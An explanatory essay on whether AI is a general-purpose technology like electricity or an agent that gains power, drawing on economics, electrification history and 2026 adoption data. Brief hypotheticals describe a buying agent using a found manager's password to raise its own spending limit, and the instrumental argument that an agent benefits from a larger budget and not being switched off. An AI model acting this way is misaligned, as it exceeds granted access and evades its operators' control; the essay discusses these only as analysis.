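# Is AI a General-Purpose Technology Like Electricity or Money, or an Agent That Can Gain Power?

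## What is being claimed when AI is compared to electricity or money?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that once needed human thought, such as translating a text, writing software or answering a customer's question. One view groups AI with electricity, markets and money, technologies that changed societies but have no aims or power of their own. The opposing view is that AI systems pursue goals, and that they gain power as they come to control software, money, machines and people.

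The dispute runs together five claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- AI belongs to the class that economists call general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy uses, which keep improving and which prompt further inventions.
- AI will spread slowly, over decades, as electricity did.
- AI has no agency: it does not act in order to bring anything about.
- AI therefore cannot hold power.
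- Governments should regulate AI as they regulated earlier technologies.

These claims are of different kinds. The claim about agency describes what AI is, and the claim about how fast AI will spread is a forecast. The claim about regulation concerns what people ought to do, so facts alone can't settle it without some view of which harms matter most. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it.

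A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that the economic and safety arguments for this view hardly overlap. The economic argument is that better AI will not by itself remove the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can keep AI systems under control without first working out how to give them the right values. The guide points out that a reader can coherently accept one and doubt the other.

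### One purchasing system, run two ways

The word "AI" also covers different ways of setting up the same software, and a claim can be true of one setup and false of another. In one setup, a clerk tells a chatbot that the firm's warehouse is running low on cardboard boxes, and the chatbot drafts an order with a supplier, a quantity and a covering note. The clerk corrects the quantity and sends the order, which would not go out otherwise.

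Now suppose the firm connects the same software to its stock database, to suppliers' websites and to a payment account, with a standing instruction to keep the warehouse stocked as cheaply as possible. Every night the system checks the stock, compares prices, places orders and pays for them, and the clerk sees a statement at the end of the month. When a supplier cancels, the system orders from another.

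The AI model is the same in both cases. An AI model is a trained network that turns an input into an output, here a request into text. An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it takes many steps towards a goal. The model receives the instruction and the stock figures, and its output names an action, such as searching a supplier's site. The surrounding software, often called the harness, carries out that action and adds the result to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the order is complete. The blog post *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* (2026) describes the harness as the part that routes requests, checks the model's output and sometimes overrules it. So some of what a buying agent can do comes from the harness rather than the model.

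Definitions of an AI agent vary in breadth. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) starts from a well-known textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. This definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), European officials describe an agent more narrowly, as a system that performs sequences of actions across connected tools and data sources to achieve goals, with little or no human involvement in the steps between. The same paper notes that the European Union's AI Act does not define "agent", although a buying agent would fall under the Act's broader term "AI system".

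In the ordinary sense that matters for this dispute, a tool has effects only when a person uses it and doesn't choose its own steps. The drafting chatbot comes close to that. Programmers also use "tool" to mean any software that an agent can call. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 of these software tools and sorts them by whether they permit perception, reasoning or action, and by whether they reach a narrow or an unconstrained environment. For the box-buying firm, looking up stock is perception, working out the cheapest mix of suppliers is reasoning, and paying is action. A chatbot becomes an agent largely by gaining action tools, and a browser that can buy from any website lets it do far more than a form that reaches one approved supplier.

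Infrastructure is a shared system that other activities depend on, such as a power grid or a payment network. An AI model can be infrastructure too, if thousands of firms send requests to it. Some of those firms may use it only for drafting, while others let it make purchases. The same AI system can therefore be both infrastructure and an agent.

### Agency, power and control

Agency is acting in order to bring about outcomes, and changing the action when it would no longer bring them about. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalises this idea by defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock may block a pipe perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not adjust to a wider pipe. By contrast, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would probably change it on learning that its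 customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their worked example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The chance of getting the cheese is then

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
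- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is on the right with a probability of only 0.1. This swaps the two results, and a mouse that has had a chance to learn about the change starts going left. A clockwork toy that always rolls right would have done as well as the mouse before the change, but it would keep rolling right afterward. To tell the two apart by watching them, someone has to change the setting and see whether their behavior changes.

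Whether something counts as an agent also depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. If an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the attached thermostat carries on as before and fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say much the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. The training process adapts, but the finished system generally does not once its settings are frozen. A fair test of the buying agent would be to have a supplier stop sending boxes but still take payment, let the agent see the stock figures, and watch whether it keeps ordering from that supplier.

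Other writers define agency much more strictly. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) requires an intention of one's own, an inner representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. By that definition, present AI systems have no agency. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, requires forethought, intentionality and the capacity to regulate and reflect on one's own conduct. By contrast, *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) treats agency as a spectrum and does not require mental representations. Two people can therefore agree about everything the buying agent did and still disagree about whether it has agency. The less demanding definition is more useful in a dispute about power, because consciousness bears on whether anyone could blame the system, while its ability to find another supplier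 when one route closes depends on how it adapts.

Agency is also distinct from intelligence. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that plants and insects show goal-driven and largely autonomous behaviour, which is not what people generally mean by intelligence.

Power is the ability to change one's surroundings, including what other people do. Narayanan and Kapoor define it in nearly the same way, as "the ability to modify one's environment", and distinguish it from capability, which is what a system can do when given a task and the means to do it. The drafting chatbot and the buying agent may be equally good at picking a supplier, but the agent has more power because it has access to the payment account.

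Whoever decides what a system does has control over it. The firm may give the agent delegated control over some of its purchasing, for example by letting it spend up to a monthly limit. If the agent found a manager's password in a shared folder and used it to raise the limit, it would have unauthorised control.

Given these definitions, the "therefore" in the claim about power looks less secure. Suppose the firm uses no AI, only a spreadsheet rule that buys 500 boxes whenever the stock falls below 200. The rule has almost no agency, yet money leaves the account because of it. One can say that the rule holds a little power, or that the firm holds all of it and acts through the rule. Which description is better is already part of the dispute. It is easier to show that an agent can have agency but little power. An agent that adapts very skilfully has hardly any power over suppliers once the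 bank has closed its account.

### Three meanings of "general-purpose"

The economists' term "general-purpose technology" dates from 1995, when Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg applied it to innovations such as the steam engine and electricity. *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* notes that nobody asked whether electricity was intelligent. The term instead describes how an economy uses a technology, including how many industries adopt it and how much further invention follows.

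In European law, "general-purpose" describes a single product. Article 3(63) of the AI Act, as quoted on the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models* page, covers an AI model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many systems or applications. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping before their release on the market. The Act's *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory passages that precede its articles, calls for distinguishing general-purpose models from "AI systems" for legal certainty. In the example, the network that drafts the text could be a general-purpose AI model, while the finished purchasing system is an AI system.

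The Act's definition and the economists' both depend on breadth, but *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* goes a little too far in equating them. A model could meet the legal definition on its first day on sale, before any firm had changed its operations, whereas a technology meets the economists' definition only through use across many industries over time.

"General" has a different meaning in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). AGI usually means a machine that matches human thinking in every area, although some definitions instead require a single system that can perform every economically valuable task. A technology can transform most industries without coming close to either standard, as electricity did. A system can also meet the legal definition without being AGI, because that definition does not use human ability as a standard.

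The abbreviation "GPT" adds to the confusion. Economists use it to mean "general-purpose technology", but in the names of OpenAI's models, such as GPT-4, it stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", a neural network with the transformer design that generates text after initial training on a very large amount of text.

### Who holds which view

The slogan that AI is the new electricity comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu. He expected AI to transform nearly every industry and, in a talk reported by Lynch (2017), likened fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars. In *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, Ridyard (2026) notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recently made the same comparison.

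Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control. They think its effects may be as large as those of electricity or the internet but will take decades to arrive. The same comparison can support different forecasts. Ng compared AI to electricity in 2017 to stress how broad its effects would be, and spoke of change "in the next several years", while Narayanan and Kapoor use the comparison to argue that the effects will come slowly.

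Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing AI with money in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that large AI models are best understood as a new social technology that, like a market or a bureaucracy, lets many people coordinate by summarising information. Their main example of a lossy summary, one that drops detail nobody can recover from it, is a price in money. A buyer of boxes sees the price but learns nothing about the paper mill. In their view, a large model summarises the texts people have written in a similar way. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, two of the group's four members, repeat its claim that it is a category error to see such models as self-motivated agents in the making.

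Farrell and colleagues only partly agree with those who compare AI to electricity. They expect its effects to be "markedly different" from those of steam or electricity, and they allow that some future artificial system could have the capacities of an intelligent agent. Their comparison to markets and print also changes what it would mean to regulate AI like earlier technologies, because the rules for markets and print include deposit insurance and libel law, which have little in common with electrical safety rules.

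The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI is an agent, not just a tool, because it can learn, change and make decisions by itself. At Davos in January 2026, he compared it to a knife that could decide on its own whether to cut salad or kill someone, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*.

Some writers on AI risk, including Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, expect sufficiently capable AI systems to seek power whatever their final aims, because resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. Money and access are therefore instrumental goals. For example, an AI agent that buys goods for warehouses can keep more of them stocked if it has a larger budget and nobody switches it off. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry as a chain in which growing capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. They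 say that people who expect superintelligence doubt anyone can prevent the step from capability to power, and so focus on keeping powerful systems from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit the power that AI systems acquire.

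## Does AI meet the economists' criteria for a general-purpose technology?

The claim that AI is a general-purpose technology is the easiest of the five to test, because economists have set criteria for the category. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three criteria are that the technology is widely used, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of how general-purpose technologies change armed forces, separates two meanings of wide use: the range of a technology's uses and their variety. Nearly every industry uses screws, so screws have a wide range, but they only fasten things together. A computer also has variety, since it can store files, calculate statistics and play films.

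The third criterion matters most to the theory. Buyers of any product gain when it gets cheaper or better, but a general-purpose technology also makes it worthwhile for them to innovate themselves, as factory owners did when they rearranged their machinery around electric motors.

### Why each sector's inventions depend on the others'

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, one sector supplies the general technology and several others apply it. The central assumption is that an applying sector gains more from improving its own technology when the general technology is better. Software that reads hospital scans, for example, is worth more if the AI model it runs on makes fewer mistakes. In turn, hospitals with good scan-reading software will pay for more use of the model, so its developer earns more by improving it.

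This feedback can sustain growth for a long time, but it also leaves investment too low. Suppose one AI developer supplies both hospitals and insurers. The developer can upgrade its model for $50 million, and each industry can build an application of its own for another $50 million. The value that results in each industry, in millions of dollars, depends on which of these inventions exist:

| | No application | Application |
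|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0 | 40 |
| Upgraded model | 20 | 100 |

An application adds $40 million with the old model and $80 million with the upgraded one. If everyone invests, the two industries together produce $200 million at a cost of $150 million. The net gain of $50 million is larger than that of any other combination.

Suppose the price of the model splits the value in each industry equally between developer and user. Even if the hospitals were sure of the upgrade, they would keep only $40 million of the $80 million that their application adds, which is less than the application costs. The same is true for the insurers. With no applications in either industry, the developer would earn $20 million from an upgrade that costs $50 million. So nobody invests, and the economy misses out on a net gain of $50 million. In this first spillover, the developer and its users each pay the full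 cost of their own inventions, while part of the benefit goes to the other side.

The second spillover is between the industries that use the technology. Suppose a government grant pays for the hospitals' application. An upgrade would now bring the developer $30 million from hospitals and $10 million from insurers, which is still less than the upgrade costs. If the insurers built an application too, the developer would collect $60 million and go ahead with the upgrade. The hospitals would then gain $30 million from it, but the insurers have no way to charge them for that gain.

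Uncertainty makes both problems worse. Fast-changing technology is hard to predict, so firms may wait before investing, as Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) point out in *Deep learning, deep change?*. They studied deep learning, the neural-network technique behind recent AI, and found that competitive regional clusters tended to combine research with related industry. They suggest one reason may be that developers and users who work near each other can coordinate more easily.

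### The stricter test and its 24 technologies

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, in *Economic Transformations*, a history of long-term growth published in 2005, set a stricter test. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, summarise it in four parts:

- It is a single, recognisable technology.
- Users across the economy come to adopt it.
- It has many different uses.
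- It creates many spillover effects.

Twenty-four technologies meet the criteria. The oldest are the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals and the smelting of ore, followed by the wheel, writing, bronze, iron, the waterwheel, the three-masted sailing ship and printing. Those from the industrial period are the steam engine, the factory system, the railway, the iron steamship, the internal combustion engine and electricity. Those from the twentieth century are the motor vehicle, the aeroplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the internet and biotechnology. The last is nanotechnology, which was still largely a forecast in 2005.

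Money is not on the list, which leaves open whether it is a technology at all. The list is not confined to machines, since it includes three ways of organising production: the factory system, mass production and lean production, which keeps stock and waste low. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a later review by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, defines technology as the ideas behind all activities that create economic value, including ideas about how to organise a company. The review also mentions joint-stock companies and marine insurance, but as inventions that the risks of long-distance sea trade encouraged.

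The review also replaces the four-part test with six characteristics. A general-purpose technology is linked to technologies that support it, technologies it makes possible, and technologies resulting from it that change society. It also has a wide range of applications, starts out crude and grows more complex, and has no close substitutes. The last characteristic excludes the felt-tip pen, which the economic historian Alexander Field had offered as an example of something "general-purpose" but unimportant.

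Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject the condition about substitutes. They note that everyone accepts electricity as a general-purpose technology, even though gas companies competed with electricity companies for household customers in the 1930s. People can still translate documents and draft letters without AI, more slowly and at greater cost. A strict reading of the condition would therefore count against AI, as it would have counted against electricity when many households could cook with gas.

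Economists disagree about other borderline cases. Bekar and colleagues count the aeroplane as a general-purpose technology because most of the economy relies on it, even though it has only one broad purpose. Ding and Dafoe exclude aircraft because their propulsion systems have too few different uses. Bekar and colleagues accept that the boundary is a matter of degree, as it is between a monopoly and a market with a few large firms.

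### What researchers have measured

Most attempts to measure whether AI qualifies cover years before 2020, so their figures are out of date. The most detailed, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022), uses four methods to identify AI patents among US patents granted between 1990 and 2019: a keyword search, citations to AI research, and separate classification methods from the World Intellectual Property Organization and the US patent office. The keyword search found 67,187 AI patents, and the patent office's method found 595,047.

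To test for continued improvement, they measured how fast AI patenting grew. By all four methods, growth slowed between 1990 and the early 2000s and picked up from 2010. In the last years of the data, two methods showed growth speeding up and two showed it slowing down. Patent counts are an indirect measure because they track how much people invent, not how well the inventions work. But AI meets this criterion most easily. AI models in 2026 can complete much longer and harder tasks than those of 2019, which is consistent with comparing AI to electricity.

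Breadth is harder to measure. Hötte and colleagues calculated how widely the later patents that cite AI patents spread across fields of technology, leaving out citations within the same field. Their index is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each field's share of citations. It is 0 if every citation comes from one field, and 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75 if the citations divide equally among four. The keyword patents, the smallest set, showed the greatest breadth. A citation shows that an inventor in another field drew on AI, but not that anyone used the new invention.

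A study of research papers reached a similar result. Klinger and colleagues selected about 134,000 papers in computer science and machine learning from a public archive, then identified those on deep learning with an algorithm that groups related words. They concluded that deep learning had grown quickly, spread into new fields and had an impact there. However, because the sample came from computing, it provided little evidence about use in farming or law.

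*AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024) cites one estimate that AI could automate a quarter of work tasks in the United States, including 46 percent of those in administrative jobs and 44 percent in legal ones. It cites another that AI could automate 30 percent of hours worked. All six authors worked for Google or its parent company, which sells AI, but the estimates came from elsewhere. The paper also lists Goldfarb and colleagues, who compared emerging technologies using online job adverts, among those who see AI as a potential general-purpose technology.

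Task estimates describe what AI could do if firms adopted it, and potential alone does not meet the criterion. Bekar and colleagues give the example of hydrogen fuel cells, which had many of the right characteristics but were never efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt. In 2024 Rogers and Luccioni similarly objected that most economic activity did not use language models, and that the models might work poorly for smaller languages and communities that their training data barely covered. The studies they cited on use dated from 2018 to 2021, and workers in many occupations have since taken up language models, so the objection about use is now much weaker. The concern about uneven quality remains, because a technology can be used in every industry and still work badly for some users.

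The remaining criterion is whether AI prompts further inventions. Patent offices often file one patent under several technology classes, so Hötte and colleagues counted how many classes AI patents also fell into, using two scales, the finer of which had 674 classes. All four sets of AI patents showed the features of a general-purpose technology more strongly than the average US patent. Other technologies that economists had proposed as general-purpose showed similar trends, which is some reassurance that the measures are valid.

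More recent evidence comes from the software tools that developers build for AI agents to call. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 of these tools to study what agents can do, but its data also bear on this criterion. Each tool makes a model more useful, and many tools become more useful when the model improves. This is close to the relation between z and T in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model. However, a count of tools doesn't measure their value, and many of them may have few users.

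Rogers and Luccioni also argue that ChatGPT suddenly became popular because of a simple interface built on existing models, rather than new technology. They are probably right about the cause, but a simple interface is itself a complementary invention, so it counts in favour of AI under the third criterion.

On this evidence, AI meets the improvement criterion. There is also good evidence that it leads to further inventions, and it is much closer to wide use than it was when researchers collected most of the data. We don't need to know exactly when AI became a general-purpose technology to classify it as one. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, but that the years between are open to argument. AI also doesn't have to produce a visible jump in national productivity first. They count the laser as a general-purpose technology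 even though it fitted into existing industries without much disruption.

### Whether AI is one technology

Of the criteria for a general-purpose technology, AI least clearly meets the requirement that it be a single, recognisable thing. Rogers and Luccioni say that even language models fail it. Their working definition of a large language model is one that can generate text, was trained on at least a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and can be adapted to other tasks using what it has learned. This definition covers the models behind ChatGPT, but also much simpler programs that predict the next word from counts of word sequences, provided the counts come from enough text. The term "AI" is broader still, and includes image recognition and systems that recommend films.

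The patent data give this objection some support. The four methods used by Hötte and colleagues together identified 735,565 AI patents but agreed on only 1.36 percent of them. That figure overstates the disagreement somewhat, because one method, a keyword search, found so few patents that the overlap could not have exceeded about 9 percent. Even so, the roughly 10,000 shared patents make up only about 15 percent of those the keyword search found. But all four sets showed the characteristics of a general-purpose technology, so that finding does not depend on exactly where one draws the boundary.

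Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, studied 42,971 AI inventions from patent filings between 1974 and 2018. They found that the technologies involved in AI became more closely related overall. AI's technical core stayed the same, but inventions connected with that core grew more distinct from each other.

Bekar and colleagues later softened one of their own conditions in a way that would let AI meet it. Their later definition allows "a single technology, or closely related group of technologies", which develops over time. Electricity needed dynamos, alternators, transformers and transmission lines, and no one of these was the critical invention. The general-purpose technology is the knowledge of how to generate and distribute electric power. Similarly, one could treat AI as the knowledge of how to train models on data and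 put them to use.

The reply works better for some definitions of AI than for others. Language models built on the transformer design are easy to recognise as a related group, but they have been widely used for only a few years. If "AI" means everything called by that name since the 1950s, it has a longer record and many more uses, but it includes methods with little in common. Combining the many uses of the broad definition with the clear identity of the narrow one doesn't show that AI meets the criteria under either definition.

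Simone Vannuccini and Ekaterina Prytkova proposed in 2020 that AI is better understood as a large technical system than as a general-purpose technology. The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea of a large technical system in his work on electric power networks, where equipment, companies and regulations grew together and one lagging part could hold back the rest. The parts of AI would include chips, data, training methods, data centres and the companies that run them. On this view, researchers learn more by finding which part is holding back the others than by counting how many industries use AI.

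Leusin and colleagues agree that the older framework is inadequate for AI. They argue that AI's spread is hard to measure because developers can embed it in almost any other technology, and that it combines several technical fields without clear boundaries. They add that the standard theory does not explain well how a general-purpose technology emerges, because in most models it arrives from outside the economy.

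These are good reasons to study AI as a system, but they don't show that it isn't a general-purpose technology. Electricity was Hughes's main example of a large technical system, and it is also the standard example of a general-purpose technology. The two labels suit different questions. An economist can use Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model to explain why hospitals and insurers invest too little, but explaining why a chip shortage delays both industries requires looking at the system.

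### The class and agency

The criteria all concern economic effects rather than how a system works, so a firm could adopt AI as a chatbot that drafts text or as an agent that makes purchases, and either would count towards them. Bekar and colleagues leave national growth and productivity out of their definition and look at links between technologies, but those links don't show how a system chooses its next step either.

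The list of 24 technologies includes both electricity, which has no agency, and the domestication of animals. A sheepdog changes direction when the sheep do, and it is an agent by the definition that Kenton and colleagues use, which a mouse looking for cheese can also satisfy. An economist might answer that the technology is the knowledge of how to breed and train dogs, and that the dog is only a product of that knowledge. By the same distinction, the general-purpose technology in AI is the knowledge of how to build and run AI models, and the warehouse's buying agent is one product of that knowledge.

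Some economists already describe AI in both ways. Zeytoon-Nejad's *AI and the Economy* (2026) calls it a general-purpose technology and a form of infrastructure, but also "synthetic labor" that can take over work people used to do. The essay is conceptual and offers no new measurements, and doing someone's work doesn't by itself require agency, since a calculator does it too. But the labels are compatible. Anyone who argues that AI has no aims because it is a general-purpose technology like electricity needs a further reason, since sheepdogs also belong in that category and they do have aims.

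## How far does the comparison with electricity hold?

The forecast that AI will take decades to change the economy rests largely on the history of how American factories electrified. Economists first used this history to explain a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David answered that electricity had gone through the same phase. In 1899, nearly two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery, and about 3 percent of American homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly another twenty years to reach 50 percent.

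### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used what engineers and factory owners wrote at the time to reconstruct the change. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were running, and turning them took a third to three-quarters of the engine's power. A breakdown could stop the entire factory.

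At first, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors and left everything else as it was. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the mill's shafts.

The next arrangement was group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, an early example, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 workshops. A department could shut down without stopping the others, and factories typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel usually made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving lowered total costs by about 1 percent at most.

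Unit drive put a separate motor on each machine. In the 1890s most engineers advised against this for all but the largest machines, because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. A motor that drove a group of machines only had to meet their average combined load plus a margin, while a motor on a single machine had to meet that machine's peak load.

The large gains came from redesigning the factory around unit drive. With no shafts overhead, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes above them and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

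The table compares the spread of electric motors with productivity in American manufacturing. The first column is the horsepower of electric motors, from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*, divided by Devine's totals for all power that drove machinery. The other columns are indexes that Devine took from the economist John Kendrick, with 1879 as 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
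|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Output per hour rose by 28 percent in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72 percent in the following ten. Output per unit of capital fell for four decades before it recovered, partly because many owners added motors to their existing equipment and so paid for two systems at once.

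*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) uses a broader measure, total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together. In manufacturing, total factor productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major groups of industries.

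David and Wright give several reasons for the delay. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. Even with cheap power, it didn't pay to tear down a factory that still worked, so many owners waited until the investment boom of the 1920s to build new ones. The end of mass immigration from Europe also made labour expensive. Relative to other prices, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, which gave owners a strong reason to reorganise.

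Electricity therefore did not cause the surge of the 1920s alone, but evidence from individual factories suggests that it contributed. Damron found in *Gains from factory electrification* that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified between 1905 and 1926 increased their productivity and output relative to those who did not. However, better-run firms may also have been quicker to electrify.

In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David noted that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark in its spread. That was a good reason not to be disappointed in computers by 1990. But he rejected the inference that a surge must follow, or that computers would follow the same path as the dynamo. He found that the computer's share of the services from business equipment had grown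 by 26.4 percent a year between 1979 and 1997, almost exactly the rate at which motors on the factory floor had spread between 1899 and 1914, though he thought such matches were more likely coincidences than signs of a common mechanism.

### Why measured productivity can dip first

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) modelled part of this history in *The Productivity J-Curve*. A general-purpose technology requires firms to invest in things that national accounts measure poorly, such as new procedures, reorganised departments and trained staff. The accounts record the work of creating these assets as a cost but mostly don't count the assets as output.

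Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of goods a year. It buys AI software, and ten employees spend the next year rewriting procedures and training their colleagues. Sales fall to $9 million, so output per employee appears to fall by 10 percent. But if the new procedures are worth $1 million, the firm has produced as much as before. The following year, the ten employees return to their normal work and sales reach $11 million. Measured output per employee rises by 22 percent, although the true increase is 10 percent. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

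In the published version of the model (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), official figures understate productivity growth in a technology's early years and overstate it later. For the United States, the 2018 paper put the adjusted level of total factor productivity 11.3 percent above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017, so official figures missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year over that period. Most of the effect came from software. The effect of AI investment was still small but growing, though that estimate predates ChatGPT.

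Because of the J-curve, a weak productivity figure can't show whether AI has succeeded or failed. A firm may sell less while it develops useful new procedures, but it also sells less if it wastes a year on useless ones. David made a similar point about computers, noting that firms going through such a change spend part of their resources on approaches that lead nowhere. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need separate evidence that the hidden investment is producing something of value.

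### Invention, products, use and reorganisation

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI by separating four processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use grows, including changes to organisations, social norms and laws. Narayanan gives programming as an example in slides with the same title. Language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to build simple apps, and extreme personalisation is an example of later adaptation.

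A developer can deploy a new model to everyone in a day, but diffusion takes longer because people need time to change how they work and to learn where the model goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so their use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent of adults after three years, but a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and the comparison doesn't measure how many hours people spent using each.

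They expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it could rely on the doctor's judgement, which it was supposed to anticipate.

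Their argument also covers product development. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, needed only hours to surpass the best human chess players. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers could only expand road driving as fast as safety allowed. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so a model can't learn it from text.

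### What the 2026 figures show

Firms have adopted AI much more widely since the 2024 figures. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's survey rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that pace, it would rise by 20 percentage points in a little over three years. Electric motors' share of factory horsepower took a decade, from 1899 to 1909, to rise that much. But the comparison favors AI, because a firm may count as a user when only a few employees use a chatbot, whereas horsepower measures how much of the work has switched.

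Better evidence comes from software, where AI has spread furthest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

Such a gap can arise when AI speeds up coding but not the other steps in a release. Suppose that coding takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and that design, testing and approval take the rest. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the time per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77 percent of what it was, so the team can release about 30 percent more software. This is only an illustration, because the shares are invented and coding activity isn't the same as coding speed. It also doesn't cover downloads,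 which depend on whether people want more software.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found a similar gap in larger businesses. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 percent.

These results resemble those from the years when factory owners had replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts. David saw the same pattern with personal computers in the 1980s. Firms began with whatever required the least reorganisation, such as word processing, and got better-looking documents but little change in how groups worked together.

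The 2026 evidence therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the order of events, since AI use has grown faster than measurable results. It is much less useful for judging whether the lag will last for decades. The lag for electricity was about forty years, but nothing in these surveys shows that the lag for AI will be as long, and early adoption of AI has been quicker.

### Whether the fastest users set the pace

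The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects AI to advance very quickly, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by the blogger and doctor Scott Alexander and his colleagues. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive adopters determine how fast a technology spreads.

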